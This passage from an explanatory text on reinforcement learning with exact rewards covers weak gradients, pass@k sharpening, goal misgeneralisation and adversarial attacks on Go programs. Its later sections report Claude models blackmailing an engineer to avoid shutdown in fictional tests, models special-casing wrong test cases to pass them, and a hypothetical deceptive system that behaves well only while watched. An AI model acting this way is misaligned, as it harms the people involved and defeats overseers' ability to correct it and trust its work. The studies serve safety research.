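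With $c=0.2$, once a token from a good response has become 20% more likely, the same batch cannot raise its probability any further. Many versions also subtract a penalty for drifting from a reference model.

Every token in a response gets the same advantage. If one response in a group of 16 is correct, it gets an advantage of +3.87 and each wrong response gets −0.26. If eight are correct, each correct response gets +1 and each wrong one gets −1.

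### Weak signals

The simplest possible policy has one adjustable number $z$, called a logit, and answers correctly with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Under an exact 0/1 reward, $J=p$ and

$$\frac{dJ}{dz}=p(1-p).$$

If a policy earns a reward of 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, the gradient of its expected reward with respect to the logit of $p$ is $p(1-p)$. This gradient is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ but only about 0.001 at $p=0.001$ and $p=0.999$, so the policy learns slowest when it almost always fails or almost always succeeds. Supervised training on correct answers increases $\log p$ instead, and its gradient, $1-p$, is largest when the policy almost always fails.

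The table shows how long each method takes to reach $p=0.5$ if $z$ changes at a rate equal to its gradient. The units of time are arbitrary.

| Starting $p$ | Reward gradient | Time to reach 50% by reward | Time to reach 50% by imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 13 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 108 | 5.6 |
| 0.001 | 0.000999 | 1,013 | 7.9 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 10,017 | 10.2 |

Progress is also slow when the success rate is already high. Raising it from 99% to 99.5% takes about 101 units of time, nearly as long as the 108 needed to go from 50% to 99%. GRPO's division by the standard deviation only slightly strengthens the signal from rare successes. At $p=0.001$ with groups of 16, it makes the average update about four times as large.

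Large networks have the same problem. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a bound for any model that turns raw token scores into probabilities in the standard way. Let $V(x)$ be the expected reward on input $x$ and $\sigma(x)$ the standard deviation of the reward across the model's outputs. Then

$$\lVert\nabla_\theta V(x)\rVert\;\le\;6\,L\,\Gamma\,\sigma(x)^{2/3},$$

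where $L$ is the output length and $\Gamma$ measures how sensitive the token scores are to the parameters. A model whose likely outputs all earn the same poor score gets almost no gradient, however much better it could do. The bound is loose, though. For a 0/1 reward, going from $p=0.5$ to one in a million shrinks the right-hand side 63-fold, while the one-logit gradient shrinks 250,000-fold.

Razin and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice by fine-tuning two small language models, GPT-2 and T5, on seven text-generation tasks. In three of the tasks, many inputs had low rewards that barely varied between outputs. One of these was NarrativeQA, where the model has to answer questions about stories but, before fine-tuning, often just continued the text. Reinforcement learning changed the rewards on these low-variation inputs less than on others, whereas supervised training affected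 both kinds about equally.

Poor exploration could also explain that result, so the researchers ruled it out with small classification tasks. With at most ten labels, a program can compute the exact gradient instead of estimating it from samples. They first trained each network to spread its guesses over several labels per example, then rewarded a single label. When that label was not among those from the first stage, reinforcement learning could not reach a high reward in a reasonable time, even with exact gradients, while supervised training reached one quickly.

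Raising the learning rate, sampling more randomly and adding an entropy bonus did not help on NarrativeQA. Adding a supervised phase before reinforcement learning raised the final training reward from 0.10 to 0.54. A smaller supervised phase, with 1% of the inputs and 40% of the usual steps, led to 96% of the reward that followed the full phase.

### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

A completely accurate reward can still train a policy slowly if its scores vary too little. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher*, define accuracy as the share of output pairs that a reward ranks correctly. They prove that as the reward variance shrinks, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power $-1/3$. A reward that ranks all outputs correctly but gives nearly equal scores to those the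 policy is likely to produce has perfect accuracy, yet learning from it can take arbitrarily long. For a policy with a separate parameter for each output, training is faster with some rewards that rank almost every pair incorrectly.

In their main experiment, they trained Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, with several rewards. A strong reward model stood in for the true reward. They also made a compressed version of it, with the same ranking but smaller differences between scores, and trained five imperfect reward models that correctly ranked between 59% and 66% of pairs of the policy's own outputs. The compressed reward had perfect accuracy but a variance of only 0.11, against 0.31 to 0.63 for the imperfect models. Training on it raised the true reward much more slowly than training on the imperfect models did. For the first couple of passes over the data, even training on the true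 reward itself, which had a variance of 0.26, raised the true reward more slowly than training on one of the imperfect models.

The advantage of an imperfect reward is temporary. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models and could fall as the policy exploited their mistakes. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, would offset some of the compression, but the training algorithm in this experiment did not do this.

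The two values of an exact 0/1 reward are fixed, so a designer cannot shrink the gap between them. The reward's variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the policy's output earns a 1, so how much the policy can learn from the reward depends on the policy itself. One model can learn quickly from a verified checker while another learns almost nothing from the same checker. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that which of two rewards is better for training depends on the starting policy. When a perfectly accurate reward is used only to choose among finished outputs, the highest-scoring candidate is always the best one, however close the scores are.

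### One reward, different policies

The same exact reward can also produce different policies when only the random seed changes. The seed determines, among other things, which responses the program samples. Arunkumar and colleagues' two runs with the exact verifier ended with scores of 0.838 and 0.905. The first score has a standard error of 0.019. If the second is about as precise, the difference is more than twice what the random choice of test cases would typically produce. An earlier version of the training program, which did not limit the size of updates, was also unstable across seeds. Two runs of one 4-billion-parameter model are too few to show how large the effect usually is.

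Chance has lasting effects because each update changes what the policy samples next. Suppose a policy uses each of two correct methods 10% of the time on a type of problem, and both earn the same reward. If the first few groups contain more examples of the first method, the updates make it more common, so later groups contain even more of it. With another seed, the second method might become more common instead. The two policies could have the same training reward and make different mistakes on new problems, and the proof about the reward function would apply equally to both runs.

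### When no sample succeeds

A weak gradient at least points in the right direction. In practice, training estimates the gradient from a few samples, and the estimate is often exactly zero. If the policy solves a problem with probability 0.001, a group of 16 responses contains no success with probability

$$0.999^{16}\approx 0.984.$$

In these 98.4% of cases, every score is 0, so the policy learns nothing from the group. The policy takes about 63 groups, on average, to produce its first correct response. If a run visits each prompt ten times, the chance of sampling a correct response to this one is only 15%.

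A group would need about 3,000 responses to have a 95% chance of including a success, and every response takes computing time. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared groups of 8, 16 and 32 responses before training a model with a trillion parameters. Training progressed fastest per update with groups of 32 and fastest per hour with groups of 8, so they chose 16.

Training on other prompts can help, because the network uses the same parameters for every prompt. Practice on easier problems may raise the probability of solving a hard one from 0.001 to 0.05, at which point more than half of the groups contain a success. The calculation above assumes the prompt gets no such help. A capable model might also avoid trying certain kinds of response during training, and the reward function would then never score them.

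### Rare solutions that training forgets

Engineers use pass@k to measure how many problems a policy can solve. It is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the expected value for that problem is $1-(1-p)^k$. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 includes nearly every problem that the policy solves more than about one time in a hundred.

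Training on an exact reward can raise pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct, while lowering pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts is correct. Suppose a model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Average pass@1 across the two problems rises from 16% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

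Plyusov and colleagues explain one way in which this happens. Let $\mu$ be the probability of a correct response and $\tau$ the probability of a correct response that uses some rare method. A group of $N$ responses changes the policy but contains no example of the rare method with probability

$$(1-\tau)^N-(\mu-\tau)^N-(1-\mu)^N.$$

When a policy responds correctly with probability $\mu=0.5$ and uses a rare correct method with probability $\tau=0.01$, the chance that a group of sampled responses updates the policy without including the rare method is 49% for groups of 2, 92% for groups of 8, 72% for groups of 32 and 8% for groups of 256. Very small groups often have equal scores and cause no update, while very large groups usually include the rare method. The update makes the sampled correct responses more likely. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, the rare method can become less likely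 even as the total probability of a correct response rises.

To test this, Plyusov and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with different group sizes and averaged the results over six mathematics tests.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 70.5% |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| GRPO, groups of 4 | 36.4% | 71.1% |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 38.4% | 67.5% |
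| GRPO, groups of 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% |
| F-GRPO, groups of 8 | 38.6% | 70.3% |

Accuracy rose steadily with group size, while pass@256 was lowest for groups of 8, as the formula suggests. The formula does not predict the exact minimum, because $\mu$ and $\tau$ differ between prompts and change during training.

The proposed remedy, F-GRPO, multiplies every advantage in a group by $(1-\bar R)^\gamma$, usually with $\gamma=0.5$, so prompts that the policy already solves most of the time have less influence. With groups of 8 samples, it matched the pass@256 of ordinary GRPO with groups of 32. It also raised average pass@256 in all nine combinations of three models and three training algorithms. It is not the best method on every measure, since a competing method, differential smoothing, reached 73.8% on pass@256 with an accuracy of 37.7%.

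In another experiment, only one sequence of moves counted as correct for each maze. Coverage still fell during GRPO training, even though there were no alternative solutions to lose. Improving on some mazes evidently made the model worse at others.

### Does training add abilities or sharpen old ones?

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR can teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, which is called sharpening. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) makes the best-known case for sharpening. It compares base models with their RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem ($k=1$), but the base models caught up and overtook them somewhere between tens and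 hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at $k=128$.

In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. On the 2024 AIME, the untrained model solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. The untrained model also gave high probability to the trained model's responses.

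To allow for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model could solve. For 24 of 25 problems, the untrained model had written at least one correct chain, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. (Wen and colleagues, who used a language model to check reasoning on other problems, found the trained model ahead at every $k$.)

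One reply is that these training runs were too short. The ProRL project trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer and took steps to keep its responses varied. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the project reported that the model learned to solve new problems on some difficult coding tasks and some unfamiliar tasks, but levelled off on others.

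*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), written by a team that included four of ProRL's researchers, then examined ProRL's models question by question. The starting model and the trained model had the same number of attempts at each question, generally between 1,024 and 16,384. Of 3,404 questions, both models solved 2,388 at least once and neither solved 793. The second version of the trained model solved 48 that the starting model never did, but failed to solve 175 that the starting model had solved. Luck can move a question between these groups when a model solves it only once in thousands of attempts, but luck alone should produce roughly as many gains as losses.

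The totals combine tasks with very different results. On a hard graph-colouring task, training raised accuracy from 12% to 96%, although the starting model also solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, the trained model led by 28% to 4% on the first attempt but trailed by 30% to 40% after 1,024. On three other tasks, including a second graph-colouring one, the trained model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts Wu and colleagues tried.

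### A case where training builds something new

The strongest evidence for new abilities comes from tasks designed to reveal them. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small transformer from scratch on invented rules for rewriting strings, such as replacing "dff" with "b". The model first learned to apply single rules in either direction. In reinforcement learning, it then had to reduce a long string to a given letter, writing out each step within a limit of 256 tokens. The reward depended only on the final letter and the format.

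On harder problems, applying one rule at a time takes more than 256 tokens, so the model needs shortcuts. A valid shortcut combines several rules into one step. If "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", the model can turn "bae" directly into "a". At the two hardest of five levels, the model solved none of 32 problems before reinforcement learning, even with 1,024 attempts at each, so its average success rate was very probably below 0.01%. After reinforcement learning, it solved problems at both levels within 16 attempts.

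Training had no successes to reward at these levels, and its problems came only from the three easier levels, so the ability must have come from somewhere else. The model first got better at single steps, and shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 rounds of training. By about round 12,500, shortcuts were more common than single steps, and the model increasingly reused the ones it had found. It could sample each shortcut on problems it could solve, then combine them on problems it previously could not.

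The reward did not check intermediate steps, so a response with an invalid shortcut could still receive the full reward. GRPO kept such steps rare because it compares responses to the same prompt and makes a kind of step more likely only if it is more common in successful responses than in failed ones. Abdulsalam and colleagues also tried training the model to imitate its own successful responses. The model improved faster at first but then levelled off, because it learned the invalid steps along with the useful ones.

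A repeat of the experiment used Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits, after supervised training on how to remove one gate at a time. With reinforcement learning, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at four levels of increasing difficulty, with 16 attempts per circuit. The starting model rarely solved these circuits even with 1,024 attempts. The trained model also correctly used a shortcut that training had neither demonstrated nor required, on 7 of the 9 circuits where it applied.

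These results show that training can do more than select complete solutions that the starting model already produces at a practical rate. However, the starting model failed partly because of the limit on response length. With a higher limit, it might have solved some of the same problems one step at a time. In that case, training would have taught it a shorter procedure rather than extended the range of problems it could solve in principle.

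### Where the two sides differ

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as new. Wu and colleagues point out that a language model gives every response a probability above zero, so no correct solution is strictly impossible for it. "New" therefore has to mean that the probability rises from negligible to useful, which depends on the threshold a researcher chooses. A problem that a model solves once in 10,000 attempts before training looks newly solvable at pass@256, but probably not at pass@100,000.

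The starting model also matters. In the string experiment, shortcuts never became reliably common when the original training text contained few chains of consecutive reductions, even if single reductions were frequent enough. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when it began directly from a pretraining checkpoint. It attributes sharpening in other runs to the models' earlier training on worked solutions to the same questions, which left little to discover.

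Accounts differ on when training widens the range of problems a model can solve. Tang and colleagues found that pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept improving, which they describe as a phase of discovery followed by one of sharpening. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes the reverse order, in which early training may narrow what a model can solve and prolonged training can widen it. Tang and colleagues used a far larger model than the other studies, but no experiment has shown that size explains the difference.

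Newer measurements are also inconclusive. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter model through training on GSM8K. Its pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and its pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), pass@1 for a 14-billion-parameter model rose by 2.1 points while pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. That fall is no bigger than one problem in a set of thirty, so on its own it is weak evidence of a loss.

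If missing successes are the obstacle, supplying a few should help. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this on five models in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They found problems that each model solved very rarely or not at all in 256 attempts, and trained it on a stronger model's solutions to 20 of them. They then applied reinforcement learning, and repeated the whole cycle three times. Average pass@256 on three mathematics tests rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Both methods used the same kind of answer check, so the reward was not what held these models back. But the new solutions came from a teacher, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning would have found them.

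Loss of variety is easier to demonstrate than a lack of new abilities. According to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning began 16 responses to AIME problems in 3.2 different ways on average, compared with 15.6 for the starting model. When the researchers changed just a few of the starting model's token choices instead of training it, its pass@256 was higher than the trained model's.

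None of these studies disputes that an exact reward corrects only what the policy samples, and only in proportion to the signal that the samples provide. This limit applies to failures as well as successes. If a policy gives an unacceptable response to some prompt once in a thousand tries, 98.4% of its groups of 16 contain no such response. The verifier would reject the response every time, but it never sees it in those groups.

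## What does the policy do on inputs unlike its training?

Even an exact reward corrects only the outputs the policy samples in training. Two policies that respond to the training prompts in the same way receive the same scores, however differently they would respond to other prompts, so the reward does not favour either one. Which one a run produces depends on the network's design, its starting parameters and chance.

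This matters under distribution shift, when the inputs a policy receives in use differ from those in training. For example, the addition policy that drops every carry has an accuracy of 0.99 in training, where 1% of sums need carrying, but its accuracy falls to 0.70 if 30% of users' sums need carrying.

A designer who knows how the prompts will change can calculate the risk in advance. Let $W$ be the largest factor by which any prompt is more common in use than in training. Then

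$$\Pr[\text{wrong in use}]\;\le\;W\times\Pr[\text{wrong in training}].$$

If prompts that require carrying become 30 times as common, an error rate of 1% in training can rise to at most 30% in use. The addition policy reaches this limit because all its mistakes are on those prompts. To keep the error rate in use below 1%, the error rate in training would have to be below about 0.03%. If some kind of prompt occurs in use but never in training, $W$ is infinite and the bound doesn't limit the error rate at all.

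### Losing the skill or losing the goal

On unfamiliar inputs, a policy may stop acting sensibly, or it may do the wrong thing skilfully. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both failures in the same agent. The agent moved through a simulated 3D world and had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every episode. It received a positive reward for visiting the correct next sphere and a negative reward for visiting a wrong one. During training, the world often contained a partner bot that visited the spheres in the right order. The agent learned to follow the bot and to remember the route after the bot disappeared.

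When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it lost competence and got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced its partner with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent steered around obstacles as well as before but followed the bot from one penalty to the next. It scored far worse than an agent that moved at random, which usually scores 0 or 1. The agent's inputs included its own past rewards, so it had the information it needed to change course.

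Shah and colleagues call the second failure goal misgeneralisation. A policy fails this way when it has the abilities it needs to achieve the intended goal in a new situation, but its behaviour there fits a different goal that agreed with the intended one in training. They count a policy as having an ability if a little tuning can bring it out. "Goal" here describes behaviour, so the definition doesn't require the network to represent a goal internally or want anything.

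The reward in this experiment never favoured following the partner. However, the developers had also trained the network to predict the partner's position, which may have made following easier to learn.

The boundary between the two failures can be unclear. The addition policy answers 574 to 128 + 456 because it doesn't carry. If a handful of examples were enough to make it carry correctly, its behaviour would count as goal misgeneralisation, with "add each column" as the goal it learned. If it had to learn carrying from scratch, it would lack the skill.

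### A coin at the end of every level

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a platform game that generates a new level for each episode. The character starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles on the way.

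In training, "get the coin", "go right" and "go to the wall" all earned the same reward. Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable to find out which description fitted the agent's behaviour. The agent reached the wall in 114 episodes and carried on through it every time.

The training method also produces a critic, a second part of the system that estimates future reward and guides the updates. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. Training with the same correct reward had therefore produced a policy that moved right and a critic that gave high estimates for reaching the wall, and neither depended much on the coin.

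A policy can learn the wrong goal even if that goal doesn't match the reward perfectly in training. In a second game, a mouse had to find cheese in a maze, and during training the cheese was always in the top right corner. The trained mouse went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then trained other agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. Agents trained with larger regions did better in new mazes, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

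In a third game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the on-screen inventory. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn goals like this because they are simpler than the intended goal or offer more frequent successes.

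The researchers designed these games to produce the failure, so the results show that a correct reward doesn't prevent it, but they don't show how often it happens in ordinary training. Shah and colleagues say the same about many of their own examples.

### When success changes the situation

A distribution shift can happen without any outside change. Shah and colleagues trained an agent on a grid where each apple earned 1 point and each collision with a monster cost 1. The agent could also pick up shields. If a monster hit an agent carrying a shield, both the monster and the shield disappeared. The best strategy was to collect shields while there were monsters and apples once the monsters were gone.

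Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present throughout. The agent then ran for 200 steps. After the first 25, it had often destroyed every monster, which made further shields worthless, but it kept collecting them. It still gathered some apples, but fewer than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. During training it had earned rewards for apples and never for shields, so the rewards contained evidence that the two differed in value. In 25-step episodes, the agent lost little reward by ignoring that evidence.

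Another experiment had no separate test phase. An agent earned rewards by chopping down trees, and trees grew back faster when more of them were standing. At first the agent rarely managed to chop anything, so there were usually about ten trees, and chopping faster always earned more reward. Once the agent became good at chopping, it cleared nearly all the trees, and its reward stayed close to zero for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave trees alone when few remained, and the population recovered to between six and nine.

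The exact reward corrected the agent here, but only after the damage had lowered its score. In another version, trees could not grow back once the last one was gone. The agent drove them extinct, so later learning could not restore them.

### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Its rules determine who has won, so a reward for winning is clearly correct. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. It chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations.

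*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained specifically to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponent won more than 99% of games when KataGo used no search, and more than 97% when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level. Training the opponent took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent itself loses to human amateurs.

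The adversarial policy wins by leading KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small enemy group and then capturing the ring. People easily learn to see this danger, and human experts have used the same trick against KataGo and other leading programs. This is a failure of competence, because KataGo plays well in almost all positions but misjudges ring-shaped groups, which it rarely had to defend in self-play.

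Several defences have reduced the problem without removing it. KataGo's developer added hand-made ring positions to its practice games. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested the resulting programs and built two defences of their own. In the first, an attacker learned to beat the program and the program then learned to beat that attacker, for nine rounds. The second used a different type of neural network.

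The table gives results for new attacks on the first two kinds of defence. A visit is one step of the program's search, and 64 visits per move are enough for superhuman play. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, the team's plain-language summary.

| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo with practice positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
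| KataGo with practice positions, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo with practice positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo with practice positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

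The defended programs learned to beat the attacks they had practised against. After nine rounds, the program usually beat all the earlier attackers when it used at least 16 visits. But small variations in the shape or position of the ring could still defeat it, although people find these variations no harder to deal with. In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. Training the separate attacker took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program it beat.

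Changing the type of network did not help either. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the ring attack also works against several other programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt. All of them used convolutional networks, which process the board in small overlapping patches, so Tseng and colleagues trained a program built on a transformer. The same attack beat it consistently. They now suspect that self-play is the cause, because playing an opponent with the same blind spot gives a program little incentive to explore these positions.

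KataGo's ordinary play is as strong as ever. The world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1 in July 2026 (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*), but he started two stones ahead and still lost the first game badly. The head start was worth about 17 points (羊城晚报, 2026, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*). A month later the former champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people can beat the best programs by deliberately playing badly, even after giving them a nine-stone head start (凤凰网, 2026, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*). His remark suggests that the weakness persists, but it is not a test of current networks.

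### Good behaviour that did and did not transfer

Language models meet a far wider range of situations than Go programs do. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes a case in which training to avoid harm did not transfer to a new setting. In fictional tests where they worked with software tools, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers concluded that this happened mainly because nearly all of the examples that taught the models to avoid harm were ordinary conversations without tools.

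Researchers tried several ways of closing the gap in Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests involving blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 scenarios much like the tests, in which the model always behaved well, reduced the rate only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%.

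A much smaller set of examples, less similar to the test, worked equally well. In these conversations, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, so the model had no decision of its own to make and no tools to use. Training on 3 million tokens of them again reduced the rate to about 1%, while the near-copies of the test took 85 million tokens. The result depended on the quality of the advice, since the rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's published principles for the model.

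The two kinds of training differed more in a broader automated audit, where training on near-copies did not reduce misbehaviour and the model trained on advice did best. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained partly on near-copies, almost never resorted to blackmail in the original test, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training. Sonnet 4.5's near-perfect score on the blackmail test was therefore weak evidence about its behaviour elsewhere.

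No exact checker for ethical behaviour exists, and most of these experiments trained the model to imitate good examples instead of using reinforcement learning. The team reports similar effects from reinforcement learning on the same prompts with suitable rewards. It also found that the model improved faster on the three tests when conversations about harmful requests included tool descriptions and more varied instructions, even though the tools were never useful for the requests.

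### Correct answers with the wrong reasoning

In all these cases the new inputs differed from the training inputs, but *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal et al., 2025) reports a failure in which the training and test problems came from the same distribution. Each programming problem had several test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass every test case only by special-casing the wrong one, which the researchers counted as a hack.

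Researchers first told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests by any means, including special exceptions, and it produced hacks 28% of the time. They kept only the honest solutions, 146 in all, using another language model as a judge and checking many by hand. They then removed the instruction that had encouraged hacking and trained the model to imitate these solutions. On new problems, the trained model hacked significantly more often than before training. When they left the instruction in the training examples, the hack rate fell.

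The likely explanation is the reasoning that came before the honest programs. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the examples, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. Training on this reasoning therefore made the model more likely to think about passing tests, which sometimes led it to hack on new problems. Training on the honest programs themselves had too weak an effect to outweigh this.

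The same examples also increased hacking in GPT-4o. They reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which already hacked often. But in every model, hacking was more common after this training than after training that kept the original instruction.

This experiment trained the model to imitate selected examples. In reinforcement learning with an exact checker, hacks would also receive low scores, and updates would make them less likely. Azarbal and colleagues say that their procedure is almost certainly not why leading models exploit their tests. They also did not train on the programs without the reasoning, which would have tested their explanation directly.

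### Would more varied training fix it?

There is good evidence that the training data in these experiments was too narrow. In the grid with monsters, an agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure.

A small change to the training levels can have a large effect because it makes looking for the coin earn more than ignoring it. A policy that ignores the coin now misses a reward of 10 in up to one level in fifty, so it averages up to 0.2 points less than a policy that looks for it. The agent also sometimes touches a misplaced coin by accident, and the updates can reinforce that success. The addition policy, in contrast, learned nothing from its carrying prompts because it never got one right. Rare training cases help only if the policy sometimes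 succeeds on them, or if practice on other cases carries over.

The designers also have to know what to vary in training. In CoinRun this is obvious to anyone who has seen the agent fail. But Shah and colleagues point out that many features of the world stay the same throughout training. Their example is an assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange a woman's social life. Because she usually met friends in restaurants, the assistant might learn to book restaurants rather than whatever she prefers. Including a pandemic in the training data would fix this, but few designers would have thought of it.

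Go is a harder test of the reply. The researchers knew the type of attack, could generate examples automatically, and had an exact reward and a program of superhuman strength. Nine rounds of training still didn't cover all the variations of the attack. More varied training was worth doing because it made attacks take more compute, but it didn't justify concluding that no low-compute attack remained.

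Some methods are meant to work without examples of every situation. Designers could train several policies that all do well in training and have a person decide whenever the policies disagree. In CoinRun, a policy that goes to the coin and one that runs right would disagree as soon as the coin moved. Shah and colleagues note that such a system may ask for help too often if it requires unanimous agreement, and it also takes a lot of computation. It cannot detect a failure that all the policies share.

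Designers can also train the policy further on unlabelled experience from the new situation. *CoinRun* (2023) reports an agent that learned to seek the coin after further training in levels with the coin elsewhere, although it received no information about rewards there. The designers don't have to score the new levels, but they still need access to them.

### Was the reward ever fully specified?

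A second reply is that the fault lies in the reward after all, because the designers haven't finished specifying a reward if it leaves open what the policy should do in new situations. Whether this is right depends on the case.

In one experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested it in mazes that contained a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time. The training reward did not determine whether colour or shape was supposed to matter. If the designers wanted the agent to seek lines, they had to specify that in the reward or through further examples.

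In CoinRun, however, the reward function already covers the new levels. It gives 10 for touching the coin, wherever the coin is, and 0 for reaching the end without it. The rules of Go likewise determine the winner of a game with a ring-shaped group. In both cases, training computed the reward in only some of the situations that the reward function covers.

If the specification includes the training situations as well as the reward function, a proof that the reward function is correct covers only part of it. The proof doesn't cover the training situations, which are a set of samples. Defining the specification this way is still reasonable, and it draws attention to the training situations as something designers can improve.

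Langosco and colleagues' account of the difference also suggests a practical test, which is to compute the training reward on the behaviour that went wrong. A high score means the reward is faulty, while a low score means the reward was right about this case and the policy failed to generalise. The CoinRun agent scores 0 when it runs past the coin, so it failed to generalise.

The test is less decisive when people provide the scores. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that gave detailed advice on shoplifting despite being trained to be harmless. It may have learned to be informative from innocent questions and then answered harmful ones the same way. But the people who rated its answers were told to put helpfulness first, so they might have scored the shoplifting advice highly, in which case the fault was in the reward.

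### Two accounts of what training produces

A correct reward doesn't determine what a policy will do. Training is an optimisation process that searches for a network with high scores. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, an influential 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, considers the possibility of mesa-optimisation, in which the resulting network is itself an optimiser that compares possible actions by an objective of its own.

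The network's own objective only has to produce high scores in training, so it may differ from the reward. Researchers therefore distinguish outer alignment, the match between the reward and what the designers want, from inner alignment, the match between the reward and the network's own objective. A proof that a reward function meets its specification contributes to outer alignment if the specification captures the designers' intent, but it has no bearing on inner alignment.

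The most serious version of the argument concerns deception. Shah and colleagues describe two capable systems, one that does the task as intended and one that has a different goal but understands that its developers will shut it down if it behaves badly. Both behave well throughout training, so an exact reward gives them the same scores. The second would behave differently once it expected that it could do so without being shut down. The argument is a hypothetical one about what a correct reward permits, and it does not show that training is likely to produce such a system.

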